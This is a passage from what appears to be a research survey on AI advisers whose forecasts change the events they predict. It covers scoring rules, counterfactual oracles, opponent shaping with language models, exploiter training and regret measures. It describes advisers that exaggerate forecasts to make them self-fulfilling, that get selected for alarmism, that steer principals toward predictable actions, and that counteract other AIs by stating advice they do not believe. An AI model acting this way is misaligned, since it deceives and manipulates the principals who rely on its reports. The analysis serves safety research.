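Another possibility is to audit the forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the report and the underlying probability. The attack example fits one of Chan's models exactly. If the expected penalty is half the squared gap, the adviser's best forecast falls from 100% to 70%, and if it is five times the squared gap, to 61%. No finite penalty brings the forecast to 60%, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty and still improves the score. Replacing the accuracy reward with a flat reward, while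 keeping the audit, does work. But this assumes an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the truth, and anyone who could do that reliably would have little need for the adviser. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues keep the accuracy score but subtract an estimate of the uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. In the attack example, that leaves only the miscalibration column of the table, so the 60% forecast scores best. The estimate needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and is then correct on average but very noisy. A rent adviser could easily collect such repetitions, but a military adviser could not, because a second crisis is rarely independent of the first. When several forecasts are self-consistent, they all get a perfect score, so this method does not solve the bank's problem.

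### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

A more radical approach breaks the link between influence and reward. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. In a small random share of cases, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its best policy is therefore to report what would happen if nobody read the report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the reward.

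Forecasts still affect outcomes when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company headed for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones investors read. In the attack example, if silence has the same effect as a forecast of zero, the oracle reports 30%, but the true chance is 45% once the government has read the forecast.

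Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks will read it. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. A government can use the 30% to decide whether to respond at all, but not to decide how many troops it will need after the news is out. *Counterfactual Planning* also confines the erasures to the system's planning model, so that no real crisis has to go without advice.

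The original design fails if an adversary can see the output, because an erasure has to hide the answer from the neighbor as well as the government. If the neighbor has tapped the line and reacts to the tapped forecast as it did to the published one, the scored cases again follow 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and announcing certainty is again the best policy. A copy of the model would be almost as useful to the neighbor as a tap. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate the second one's influence, but an adversary with a copy could still do so.

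Heitzig would still ask the oracle about events that its answer can affect, but a fixed rule would determine the range it reports, so it could not choose its answer. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent value that someone would reach by asking repeatedly, so here the oracle would report "30% to 60%". This simple result requires that the true chance never fall as the forecast rises. An attacker who avoids whichever gate the forecast names breaks this condition. The range can also be too wide to use. A version that includes every self-consistent forecast would give the bank's depositors a range of at least 10% to 90%.

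### Forecasts for each possible action

The adviser could instead forecast what would follow from each action and leave the choice to the principal. Boeken and colleagues proved that if the developer knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the variable it is conditional on. For example, if a forecast can affect infections only through a health ministry's decision on social distancing, then "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays true whatever the ministry decides in response.

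An adviser rewarded for accuracy may have no reason to give the correct answer, even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that also applies to diplomacy. In a diplomatic version, talks would succeed with probability 50% and an ultimatum with probability 25%. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the government opens talks and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser gives talks only a 20% chance, the government issues the ultimatum and the expected error falls to 0.1875, because the ultimatum's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody can show that the figure for talks was false, since no talks took place.

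One fix is to reward the adviser with the principal's own payoff, plus an accuracy bonus smaller than the difference in payoff between any two actions. If success is worth 1, that difference is 0.25 here, so a bonus below 0.25 never makes it worthwhile for the adviser to push the government toward the ultimatum. The principal must be able to state its payoffs as numbers and know the smallest gap between them. This fix also gives the adviser a stake in events, so it would gain by influencing the adversary on the principal's behalf.

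*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) offers a fix that doesn't require the principal to put a value on outcomes. Two advisers forecast the results of every action, and each earns its own accuracy score minus the other's. Pushing the government toward a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains. Suppose one adviser gives talks a 20% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. The other can report 50%. If the government believes the more hopeful forecast for each action and therefore opens talks, the honest adviser wins by 0.09 on average. Hudson's main proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became more accurate about the actions they induced but less accurate overall. The user's payoff stopped improving early without the competition but kept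 rising with it.

If the adversary can read the forecasts, the forecasts no longer affect events only through the principal's choice, so the condition in Boeken and colleagues' theorem fails. An attacker who reads "if the guard is at the main gate, expect an attack at the side gate" can attack the main gate instead. The developer could restore the condition by making the forecast conditional on the attacker's choice as well, but the forecast would then just be the table of losses for the two gates. It would not predict which gate the attacker will choose, which is what the principal wanted to know.

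Competition between advisers does better in this respect, at least in the attack example. Suppose the neighbor reacts to the average of two published forecasts. If the honest adviser publishes 60% and the other publishes 100%, the true chance becomes 70%, and the honest adviser wins by 0.08. An adviser that publishes 60% can never expect to lose, whatever the other does. This result is specific to the neighbor's reaction in this example, and it would not hold if the advisers colluded.

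### Separating prediction from reward

The designs so far change the adviser's reward for a forecast. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would let a system predict its own effects in full but never train it on them. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset. No reward depends on what happens after deployment, and developers may not choose between versions by how well they performed there. A separate program, whose rules people can read and audit, decides which answer to release.

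In the attack example, the program would query the predictor for the result of publishing each possible number p, get back 0.3 + 0.5*p, and publish 60%, the only self-consistent forecast. Nothing in the predictor's training favored 100%. For the bank, the program would find three self-consistent forecasts and choose one by a written rule, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is presumably 10%.

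This design copes best with an adversary who sees the output, because the predictor takes publication as given and does not rely on secrecy. But a fixed data set contains little about how an enemy would react to forecasts that haven't been published yet, and Bengio and colleagues exclude data selected to mislead, which an enemy would certainly try to supply. Their safety argument, that dangerous predictors are rare and nothing in training favors them, is also theoretical, and it leaves out systems in which several such predictors interact.

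*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) puts the restriction in the reward. The developer marks part of the world as delicate, in this case the adversary's beliefs. Training then credits the adviser only with effects that do not pass through those beliefs, by computing the reward as if the adversary held the beliefs it would have held under some default advice. The adviser may still change those beliefs as a side effect, but it is not rewarded for doing so. Experiments cannot measure this kind of credit for effects over more than one step, so the developer needs a trustworthy causal model of the adversary.

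In a contest, the method also removes much of what the principal wanted, because deterrence works through the adversary's beliefs. In the negotiation game, an adviser trained this way would always recommend holding firm and give up the gain from a visible commitment. Farquhar and colleagues had different cases in mind, such as a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes. They also require the delicate part to be robust against accidental influence, but a nervous army on a border can be influenced by accident.

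### Steering without a model of influence

An adviser that does not represent its own influence still has that influence, and its developer's choices can unintentionally reward it for steering events.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a small prediction problem. A model forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the right answer is always zero, but forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary training did not teach the model to exploit this, because it corrected each forecast only for its immediate error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to give up accuracy on one step to make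 the next more predictable, even though the scoring formula had not changed and the models contained no representation of their influence.

Selection by track record has the same effect in the attack example. Suppose a ministry runs several versions of an adviser on similar borders and keeps the ones with the lowest error. A version that habitually forecasts 70% has an expected loss of 0.23, against 0.24 for the honest version, so the ministry will tend to keep alarmist versions. This pressure is weak when there are few forecasts. It would take more than 400 independent crises to distinguish even the 100% version from the honest one with reasonable confidence, so a ministry choosing after a dozen would mostly be rewarding luck. Patrol and pricing software is more exposed to this pressure because it makes many more predictions. PredPol alone sent out millions.

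In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, so better advisers may be more prone to it. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so the result shows only that a training method can amplify such an effect. To prevent this, they proposed rotating the copies of the model being trained among separate environments, so that no copy benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in their small tests but not in the recommender.

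Hudson's later work adds three routes: a model may search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, vendors may compete with each other, and a model that learned from historical data, where it had no influence, may behave differently once it has some. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests testing for the problem by asking a model what experiment its users will run next, once after telling it that they will do whatever it says and once after telling it that they will ignore it. A lean toward simple experiments in the first answer would be a sign of the problem.

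An adviser that does not model its own influence is therefore no safer by default. If its forecasts become more alarmist, it also cannot warn the principal that they help cause the events it predicts. How the adviser is rewarded and selected during training matters more here than what it represents.

### Who answers for the influence?

When the adviser publishes 100%, people on both sides of the border face an 80% chance of war instead of 60%. The neighbor's citizens did not hire the adviser and have no say in how it is scored.

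*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates steering from side effects by arguing that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. Under ordinary scoring, the attack lies on such a path because the forecast affects the attack and the attack affects the score, but a working erasure takes the attack off that path. The condition is necessary for intention but not sufficient, so finding a path does not prove that the system steered. It does show that someone created the path by choosing what the adviser's score would depend on, usually the developer or the ministry that kept the versions with the best records.

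The government's share of responsibility depends on what the adviser discloses. If the adviser reports "60%, and announcing certainty would raise the risk to 80%", a government that announces certainty anyway has chosen the extra risk and is responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues accordingly exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from their guarantees. If the adviser reports only "100%", a government that announces this raises the risk without knowing it had a choice, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever built the system to include the adversary's reaction in its forecast.

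Influencing a third party isn't wrong in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which succeeds when drivers brake and avoid the predicted crash. The purpose of the influence matters, and in some fields it may matter legally. Farquhar and colleagues note that deliberately moving the market price of an asset may count as manipulation. A trading firm that rewards its adviser for profits that depend on a price the adviser can move would struggle to present the movement as an accident, even if no employee planned it.

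## How could an adviser be trained to allow for its own influence?

A developer who knows both sides' payoffs, as in the two-gate game, can work out the best policy with algebra. Against a real adversary, the developer has to learn the reaction from experience or make assumptions about it. Repeated retraining requires almost no assumptions, while opponent shaping requires many about how the adversary learns. Assumptions reduce the need for risky trials against the real adversary, but any mistake in them carries over into the advice. The developer also chooses whether to train the adviser to reduce forecast error or the principal's losses, and that choice determines what kind of influence training rewards.

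### Retraining on fresh outcomes

Retraining requires only a record of what the adviser published and what happened next. The developer refits the adviser to each new batch of outcomes. If this process converges, it produces a stable policy.

The developer has to decide how long to wait between deployments. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a new model after every outcome with collecting many outcomes first. In their simulations, quick releases generally did better when people reacted weakly to the model, and slower releases did better when people reacted strongly.

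Retraining can settle on one policy when a better one exists. Miller and colleagues explain this by splitting the slope of the loss into a part calculated with the data held fixed and a part that comes from people's reaction. Retraining uses only the fixed-data part. In the coin model, with the attacker's habit at 0.3 and reaction at −0.5, the fixed-data part is 3*t* − 0.6 and the reaction part is *t*. Retraining stops at the stable value of 0.2, where the fixed-data part is zero. The reaction part is still 0.2 there, so a slightly smaller *t* would reduce the loss. The sum of the two parts, 4*t* − 0.6, is zero at the optimal value of 0.15.

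### Estimating the reaction first

Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that takes the reaction into account. The developer first deploys models with randomly chosen settings and fits a line relating the outcomes to the settings. A computer then searches, without further deployments, for the model that would do best if that line were correct.

The random settings are essential. Suppose the adviser in the coin model has always published 70% for the main gate on dry nights, and 70% of dry-night attacks came there. This record fits three different attackers equally well:

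| Attacker | Habit *m* | Reaction *e* | Best forecast for a dry night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans away from the forecast | 0.3 | −0.5 | 65% |
| Ignores the forecast | 0.2 | 0 | 70% |
| Leans toward the forecast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% |

The adviser can tell these attackers apart only by changing the forecasts, which adds to the loss. Suppose it uses *t* = 0 for 100 nights and *t* = 0.3 for another 100. The estimate of *e* would then have a standard error of about 0.2, so if the true value is −0.5, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.9 and −0.1. The loss is 0.25 a night under both rules, compared with 0.21 under the stable rule, so the trial adds 8 to the total loss. Moving from the stable to the optimal rule saves 0.005 a night, so even with a perfect estimate, it would take 1,600 nights to recover the loss added by the trial.

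The two-stage method looks better where influence is worth more. Miller and colleagues tested it on simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. It needed a few thousand samples, while a generic method that assumed nothing about how applicants react had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants reacted linearly, as the two-stage method assumes.

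*Performative gradient descent* adjusts the model in steps, estimating the reaction numerically as it goes. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) compared it with a general version of the two-stage method. In the paper's simulations, performative gradient descent improved slowly, while the two-stage version quickly reached a loss that depended on how well its assumed reaction matched the true one.

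An adviser that varies its advice only slightly can also miss a reaction. In the negotiation game, an adviser that normally recommends holding firm might try conceding on up to 10% of days. The other side would dig in throughout, and the adviser would wrongly conclude that it had no influence. To detect its influence, it would have to recommend conceding on more than half the days, for long enough that the other side noticed. Choosing a new conceding rate every morning would not help, because an opponent who learns from conduct sees only the average rate.

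*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes models that take their own published prediction as an input, so a developer can ask what would follow from each possible prediction. The researchers made the same model maximize a chosen outcome by changing only the rule for selecting the prediction. An estimate of the reaction to a prediction can therefore be used either to predict accurately or to steer the outcome.

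### Training against a growing set of opponents

When trials against the real adversary are too costly, the developer can use simulated ones. The *double oracle* method needs the rules of the game and both sides' payoffs. It starts with one policy for each side and then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the policies collected so far.
2. Find each side's best response to that solution among all possible policies.
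3. Add the new policies to the collection, and stop when neither side can improve.

In the two-gate game, suppose both sides start at the main gate. The attacker's best response is to attack the side gate, so the method adds that option. The guard's best response to that attack is to guard the side gate, so the method adds that too. Both sides now have both gates available, and solving the game gives the three-quarters mixture. Simple retraining keeps jumping between the gates because it responds only to the latest attacks, whereas the double oracle also keeps the earlier ones.

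*Policy-space response oracles* extend this idea to games too large for exact best responses by using reinforcement learning to find approximate ones. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to train DUOS, a learning rule that adjusts a player's policy after every match. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter that could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained the rule further against a mixture of opponents that included the exploiters. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ, this reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

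The resulting policy resists the opponents in the collection, but it can still fail against one it never faced in training, as KataGo did. Outside zero-sum games, the developer also has to decide which opponents to prioritize. Lee and colleagues gave more weight to exploiters that hurt DUOS most, even if they gained little themselves. An adviser trained this way might prepare for spoilers and neglect opponents who would make a deal.

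### Computing the adversary's best response

*Leader-follower optimization* finds the best policy to commit to publicly. It requires knowing the adversary's payoffs and assumes that the adversary sees the policy and chooses its best response. In a small game, the developer can find the best policy that would lead the adversary to choose each possible action, then compare those policies. In the negotiation game, the two candidates are always holding firm and conceding half the time. The developer chooses the second because it earns more.

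In larger games, the developer recomputes the adversary's approximate best response each time the policy changes. Abrupt switches in that response cause trouble here too. If the conceding rate rises from 20% to 21%, the adversary still digs in, so the principal's payoff falls and training moves the rate back toward zero. Developers can smooth the switch by assuming that the adversary usually, but not always, chooses its better option.

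Errors in the assumed payoffs can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. Suppose the other side gets 1.2, instead of the assumed 1, from digging in against a firm principal. It will then settle only if the principal concedes on at least 54.5% of days. An adviser that recommends conceding on 51% of days will earn the principal 0.49 instead of the predicted 2.49. The principal would have earned more if the adviser had ignored its own influence.

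### Shaping an opponent that learns

An adversary may learn its response gradually through repeated contact. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that opponent shaping assumes that other players are learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same. Opponent shaping aims to influence what those players learn.

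The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A player's payoff is *V*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is its own policy and *y* is the opponent's. An ordinary learner adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y*) and treats *y* as fixed. LOLA adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on *x*. Two copies of LOLA playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, and it accounts for only one learning step.

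Later methods called M-FOS and SHAPER learn by trial and error over many of the opponent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper and its opponent were both copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In each trial, they played five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after every episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff, so its training took into account how its moves affected what the opponent learned. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

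| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players because it led them to the cooperative outcome that ordinary learners usually missed. In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round, partly because its opponent had learned predictable responses. An opponent that tossed a fair coin would have broken even, and a competent enemy staff might well notice such a losing streak and change its approach. Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, with one-word moves and two options per player.

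Lee and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a player can influence an opponent's learning. Their player, DUOS, adjusts its policy from its own experience and never sees the opponent's policy or payoffs during play. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against DUOS, an ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it was the changes in DUOS's policy over time that had led the learner to cooperate.

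Shaping can go badly when both sides try it. In the game of chicken, each driver can swerve or go straight, and both do worst if neither swerves. SHAPER and M-FOS went straight, DUOS did not yield to them, and most of those games ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suspect that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit opponents because they trained only against ordinary learners. Two rival governments with advisers trained this way could run into the same problem.

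The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of model parameters, so it is impractical for language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation. Training reinforces an agent's moves that also help the other side if the agent has done well recently, and discourages them if it has done badly. The agent therefore learns a kind of reciprocity.

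Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models that had started out fairly cooperative greedy in three games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated and also resisted a greedy agent trained against them. The method needs the other side's rewards during training. A real adversary would not supply these, so the developer would have to guess them.

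### Fallible advice about a learning opponent

A developer who guesses the adversary's payoffs needs to know what happens if the guess is wrong. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who receives a simulator of the opponent or a prediction of its payoffs. The opponent is a *no-regret learner*, meaning its long-run average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have earned.

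An accurate simulator can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment. Against some no-regret learners, that number grows exponentially with the number of actions without a simulator, but only polynomially with an accurate one, even counting the rounds played against the simulator.

If the advice may be wrong, the player can sometimes check it. When each side has two actions, the player can try using an action slightly more and slightly less often than recommended. If the opponent's response changes between the two, the recommendation is close to the best commitment. In one of the paper's examples, the player can use a tempting action up to a third of the time before the opponent switches to a damaging response. The advice puts the limit at 30%, so following it earns 0.30 a round instead of 0.33. If the advice had put the limit at 40%, following it would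 have lost the player 4 a round.

Handina and colleagues proved that such checks cannot always protect the player in larger games. No method can guarantee, against every no-regret learner, both a nearly optimal commitment payoff when the advice is accurate and no regret when it is inaccurate. In some games, checking the advice takes about as many rounds as finding the best commitment without it.

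They propose a method with a weaker guarantee, in which the player tries the advice, checks the results and returns to cautious learning if the results are poor. If the opponent adapts well within every window of a known length, the player does at least as well as in some approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which neither side would gain by switching permanently to one fixed action. A game can have many such equilibria and the theorem does not identify which one applies, so the guaranteed payoff may be low. In a simulated contest between park rangers and elephant poachers, the method benefited from correct payoff predictions and fell back on safer play when they were wrong.

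### A competing adviser is not an adversary

A principal may also ask another AI for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, modelled an adviser that can predict the other AI's advice but not whether the principal will ask for it. In their model, the adviser does best by shifting its own recommendation in the opposite direction to that advice.

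Suppose the right answer is 100, the principal's own estimate is 100, and the other AI will say 120. The principal gives equal weight to each available opinion. If the principal always consults the other AI, the adviser should say 80, because 100, 80 and 120 average 100. If the principal consults it half the time, the adviser should say about 94. The principal then ends up near 97 without the other AI's opinion and near 105 with it. No single recommendation leads the principal to 100 in both cases, so the loss is highest when the adviser is unsure whether the principal will consult the other AI.

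Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simpler form of counteraction with 69 people who made forecasts as city managers. The average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that counteraction had no effect. The researchers also calculated the shifted advice from the correct answer, which a real adviser would not know.

In this model, the other AI says the same thing whatever the adviser does, and has no stake in the outcome. An adversary would respond to the adviser's attempts to counteract it, so the adviser would have to solve a game instead of correcting for a known number. The model also assumes that the principal takes each recommendation at face value, which a principal would have good reason to stop doing after discovering that the adviser says 80 when it believes 100.

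### A training loop for a language-model adviser

A developer could combine several of these methods to train a language model that advises a principal:

1. Choose a situation at random, along with how much the adversary knows. It might know nothing, know only that an AI is in use, have a record of past conduct, or see the published odds or even the day's recommendation.
2. Have the adviser state odds for each action, and draw the recommendation outside the model. A simulated principal follows it or overrides it, at a rate that varies between runs.
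3. Pick an adversary model from a varied pool and give it only the information chosen in step 1. The pool could include learners, opponents with fixed habits and language models with different instructions.
4. Let the adversary respond, and score the principal's outcome.
5. Repeat the run several times from the same starting point. Reinforce the odds that did better than the average of the other runs.
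6. Every few hundred updates, freeze the adviser, train a new exploiter against it, and add the exploiter to the pool.

Training has to score the adviser's policy over a whole run rather than each day's action. In the negotiation game, suppose the other side has settled because the principal concedes on 60% of days. Each day of conceding then earns 2 and each day of holding firm earns 3, so daily scores would teach the adviser always to hold firm. But over a whole run, conceding on 60% of days earns an average of 2.4 a day, while conceding on 20% earns only 0.8 because the other side digs in. If the adversary learns from conduct, each run must be long enough for it to notice the policy.

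Researchers have tested some of these parts separately. Piche and colleagues compared repeated runs from the same starting point and trained language models against a stored pool of their own earlier versions. Garcia Segura and colleagues scored whole trials in which the opponent kept learning. Lee and colleagues added exploiters during training, but used small networks instead of language models. All three studies trained agents that act for themselves, and none varied what the adversary knew or included a principal who could override advice. The complete loop combines these parts, and its performance is unknown.

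Scoring the adviser on the principal's outcome also rewards it for influencing the adversary, including in ways the principal might reject. A separate predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose could supply probabilities if the principal also wants them.

### When the adversary model is wrong

The loop's main weakness is the adversary model. Training against an unresponsive enemy, like ChatGPT's Russia in the NATO exercise, would lead the adviser to ignore its own influence. If the simulated enemy has exploitable quirks, the adviser will learn to use them, and the principal's simulated results will improve for reasons that don't apply to a real opponent.

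Lin and Zrnic divide the error from modelling a reaction into two parts. The statistical part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, but the part from assuming the wrong form of model remains however much data the developer collects. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar limit on how far the chosen policy can be from the best one. The error from a wrong form disappears if the true reaction is one of those the developer's model can represent.

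These guarantees can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the model is right about 90% of attackers and the other 10% behave arbitrarily. For squared error, Lin and Zrnic's limit on the extra loss from this mistake is 0.4. In the coin model, always publishing 50% gives a total loss of only 0.25.

A natural remedy is to optimize the adviser's recommendations over a set of plausible adversaries. Suppose the adviser in the negotiation game doesn't know how much the other side gains by holding out against a firm principal, and also considers an opponent who never settles. The table shows what the principal earns per day.

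| Days on which the adviser recommends conceding | Opponent gains 0.8 | Opponent gains 1.2 | Opponent gains 1.5 | Opponent never settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 2.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 61% | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 0.39 |

If the set contains only the first three opponents, conceding on 61% of days is the safe choice, and it loses only 0.10 when 51% would have been enough. If the set also includes the opponent who never settles, an adviser that maximizes the worst case will always recommend holding firm. That gives up the whole benefit of commitment to guard against one kind of opponent. Rodemann and colleagues use a similar worst-case calculation for forecasts that the wider population negates.

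Averaging over the set is less cautious. Conceding on 61% of days is better on average than always holding firm, as long as the chance of facing an opponent who never settles is below about 70%. The developer then has to choose a probability for each candidate reaction. Lin and Zrnic show how to fit these probabilities to data, but that again requires varied advice and an adversary who responds to it. For an early adviser, the probabilities would have to come mostly from judgment. The principal should be told what they are, because they can determine whether the adviser ever recommends conceding.

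## How could such advice be tested?

If the simulated adversary used in training is wrong, testing the adviser against it again will not reveal the error. It is also hard to tell from past cases whether the new adviser would have done better than the advice on record, because the adversary might have reacted differently to the new advice. Weather forecasts can be tested on past cases because the weather doesn't react to them.

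### Replaying past cases

In the negotiation game, suppose a developer tests an adviser that always recommends conceding by replaying a log of days on which the principal held firm and the adversary dug in. The adviser will score 0 a day, although the principal would have earned 2 once the adversary settled, because the log contains only the adversary's reaction to the old advice.

*Off-policy evaluation* means using an old policy's records to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a bank whose applicants adjust their finances to suit its lending policy. Two applicants who started with different finances can end up submitting identical applications, and the bank then can't tell how either would respond to another policy.

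The proposed solution is for the bank to take a first application before disclosing its policy, then give each rejected applicant a personal list of possible changes and the chance of approval after each one. The bank therefore sees people both before and after they react. The method assumes that applicants consider only the listed changes and that their sensitivity to costs follows a particular statistical distribution. A negotiator could similarly ask for the other side's opening position before publishing a policy, although an adversary who expected this would have reason to misstate that position.

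Old records can still help an AI learn a game. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3 studied replays of other players' matches and improved its strategy in three games, rising from 27th place to 15th in one of them. But its ranking came from new matches, played against a fixed pool of opponents that could not change their strategies in response.

### External regret and policy regret

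*Regret* is the difference between what a player earned and what the best alternative would have earned. *External regret* calculates the alternative's earnings using the adversary's actual choices, while *policy regret* uses the choices the adversary would have made in response to the alternative.

In the negotiation game, a principal who always holds firm while the other side digs in earns 1 a round. Conceding against the same recorded choices would have earned 0, so external regret is zero. A visible policy of conceding half the time would have earned 2.5, so policy regret is 1.5 a round.

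The size of policy regret depends on which alternatives the player is compared with. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) compares what the player earns with what repeating a single action throughout would earn. The best such action here is to concede every day, which earns 2, so policy regret by that definition is only 1. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) also allows randomized alternatives, which makes policy regret the full 1.5.

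Arora and colleagues proved that the two goals can conflict, and that when they do, any player with little regret of one kind must have a lot of the other. In a version of their example with one payoff slightly changed, the opponent rewards consistency. Each round, the player chooses A or B. If the player's previous two moves were the same, repeating that move earns 0.6 and switching earns 1. If they were different, the player earns nothing that round.

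A player who always chooses A earns 0.6 a round, the most that any strategy can sustain, and has no policy regret. But B would have earned 1 in every round against the same history, so the player's external regret is 0.4 a round, and a reviewer who replayed this player's record would recommend choosing B every time. A player with no external regret has to switch often and can't average more than about 0.53. In the original version, repeating earns 0.5, and the pattern A, A, B, B avoids both kinds of regret, so the conflict between them requires a payoff slightly above 0.5.

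They also found that the conflict disappears when both sides use learning rules that have no external regret and barely respond to the last few rounds. Neither side then has policy regret. But the measure gives the alternative action only a limited number of recent rounds to take effect, and a slow learner hardly reacts in that time. In the negotiation game, two such learners would end up with the principal holding firm and the other side digging in. The principal would have almost no policy regret on this measure, even though a long run of conceding would have persuaded the other side to settle.

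*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this restriction on opponents and proposes a measure in which both the opponent and the alternative strategy can respond to the history of play. For example, two tit-for-tat players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 a round by cooperating. Each has an external regret of 2 a round, because defecting against the recorded cooperation would have earned 5. On the new measure, their average regret approaches zero over time, because defection would have brought retaliation.

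Liu and colleagues proved that a learner cannot always achieve this. The alternative strategy must change slowly, and both it and the opponents must have imperfect memories. Even an opponent that remembers only the previous round can be a problem. If it refuses to yield whenever it refused in the previous round, it can keep refusing forever, because each refusal leads to the next. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially.

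Arora's 2026 paper assumes that the adversary reacts only to a fixed number of the learner's recent policies, that small changes in policy cause small changes in its reaction, and that the learner's observations are informative enough. Total policy regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the average regret takes about four times as many episodes. If the adversary's memory has no limit, no method can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. The assumption of small reactions to small changes excludes the best-responding negotiator, who switches abruptly when the conceding rate passes one half.

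*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) describes an adversary that chooses its behavior permanently after seeing the learner's first policy. The learner's external regret is zero, and it could have earned more only by starting with a different policy. A developer could not detect this loss from that game alone and would have to try different policies on fresh opponents.

### Training an attacker

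Exploitability is hard to measure exactly because the calculation requires searching every possible course of the game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find a good reply to an agent's strategy. Its results came close to the exact figure in small games, and it also learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, in large ones. The attacker may miss the best reply, so the true exploitability could be higher than the estimate.

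A developer could freeze an adviser, train a separate attacker for each level of access, and report the loss at each level. For the two-gate game, the results would look like this:

| What the attacker has | Guard always at main gate | Three-quarters mixture, drawn outside the model | Three-quarters mixture, drawn by the model |
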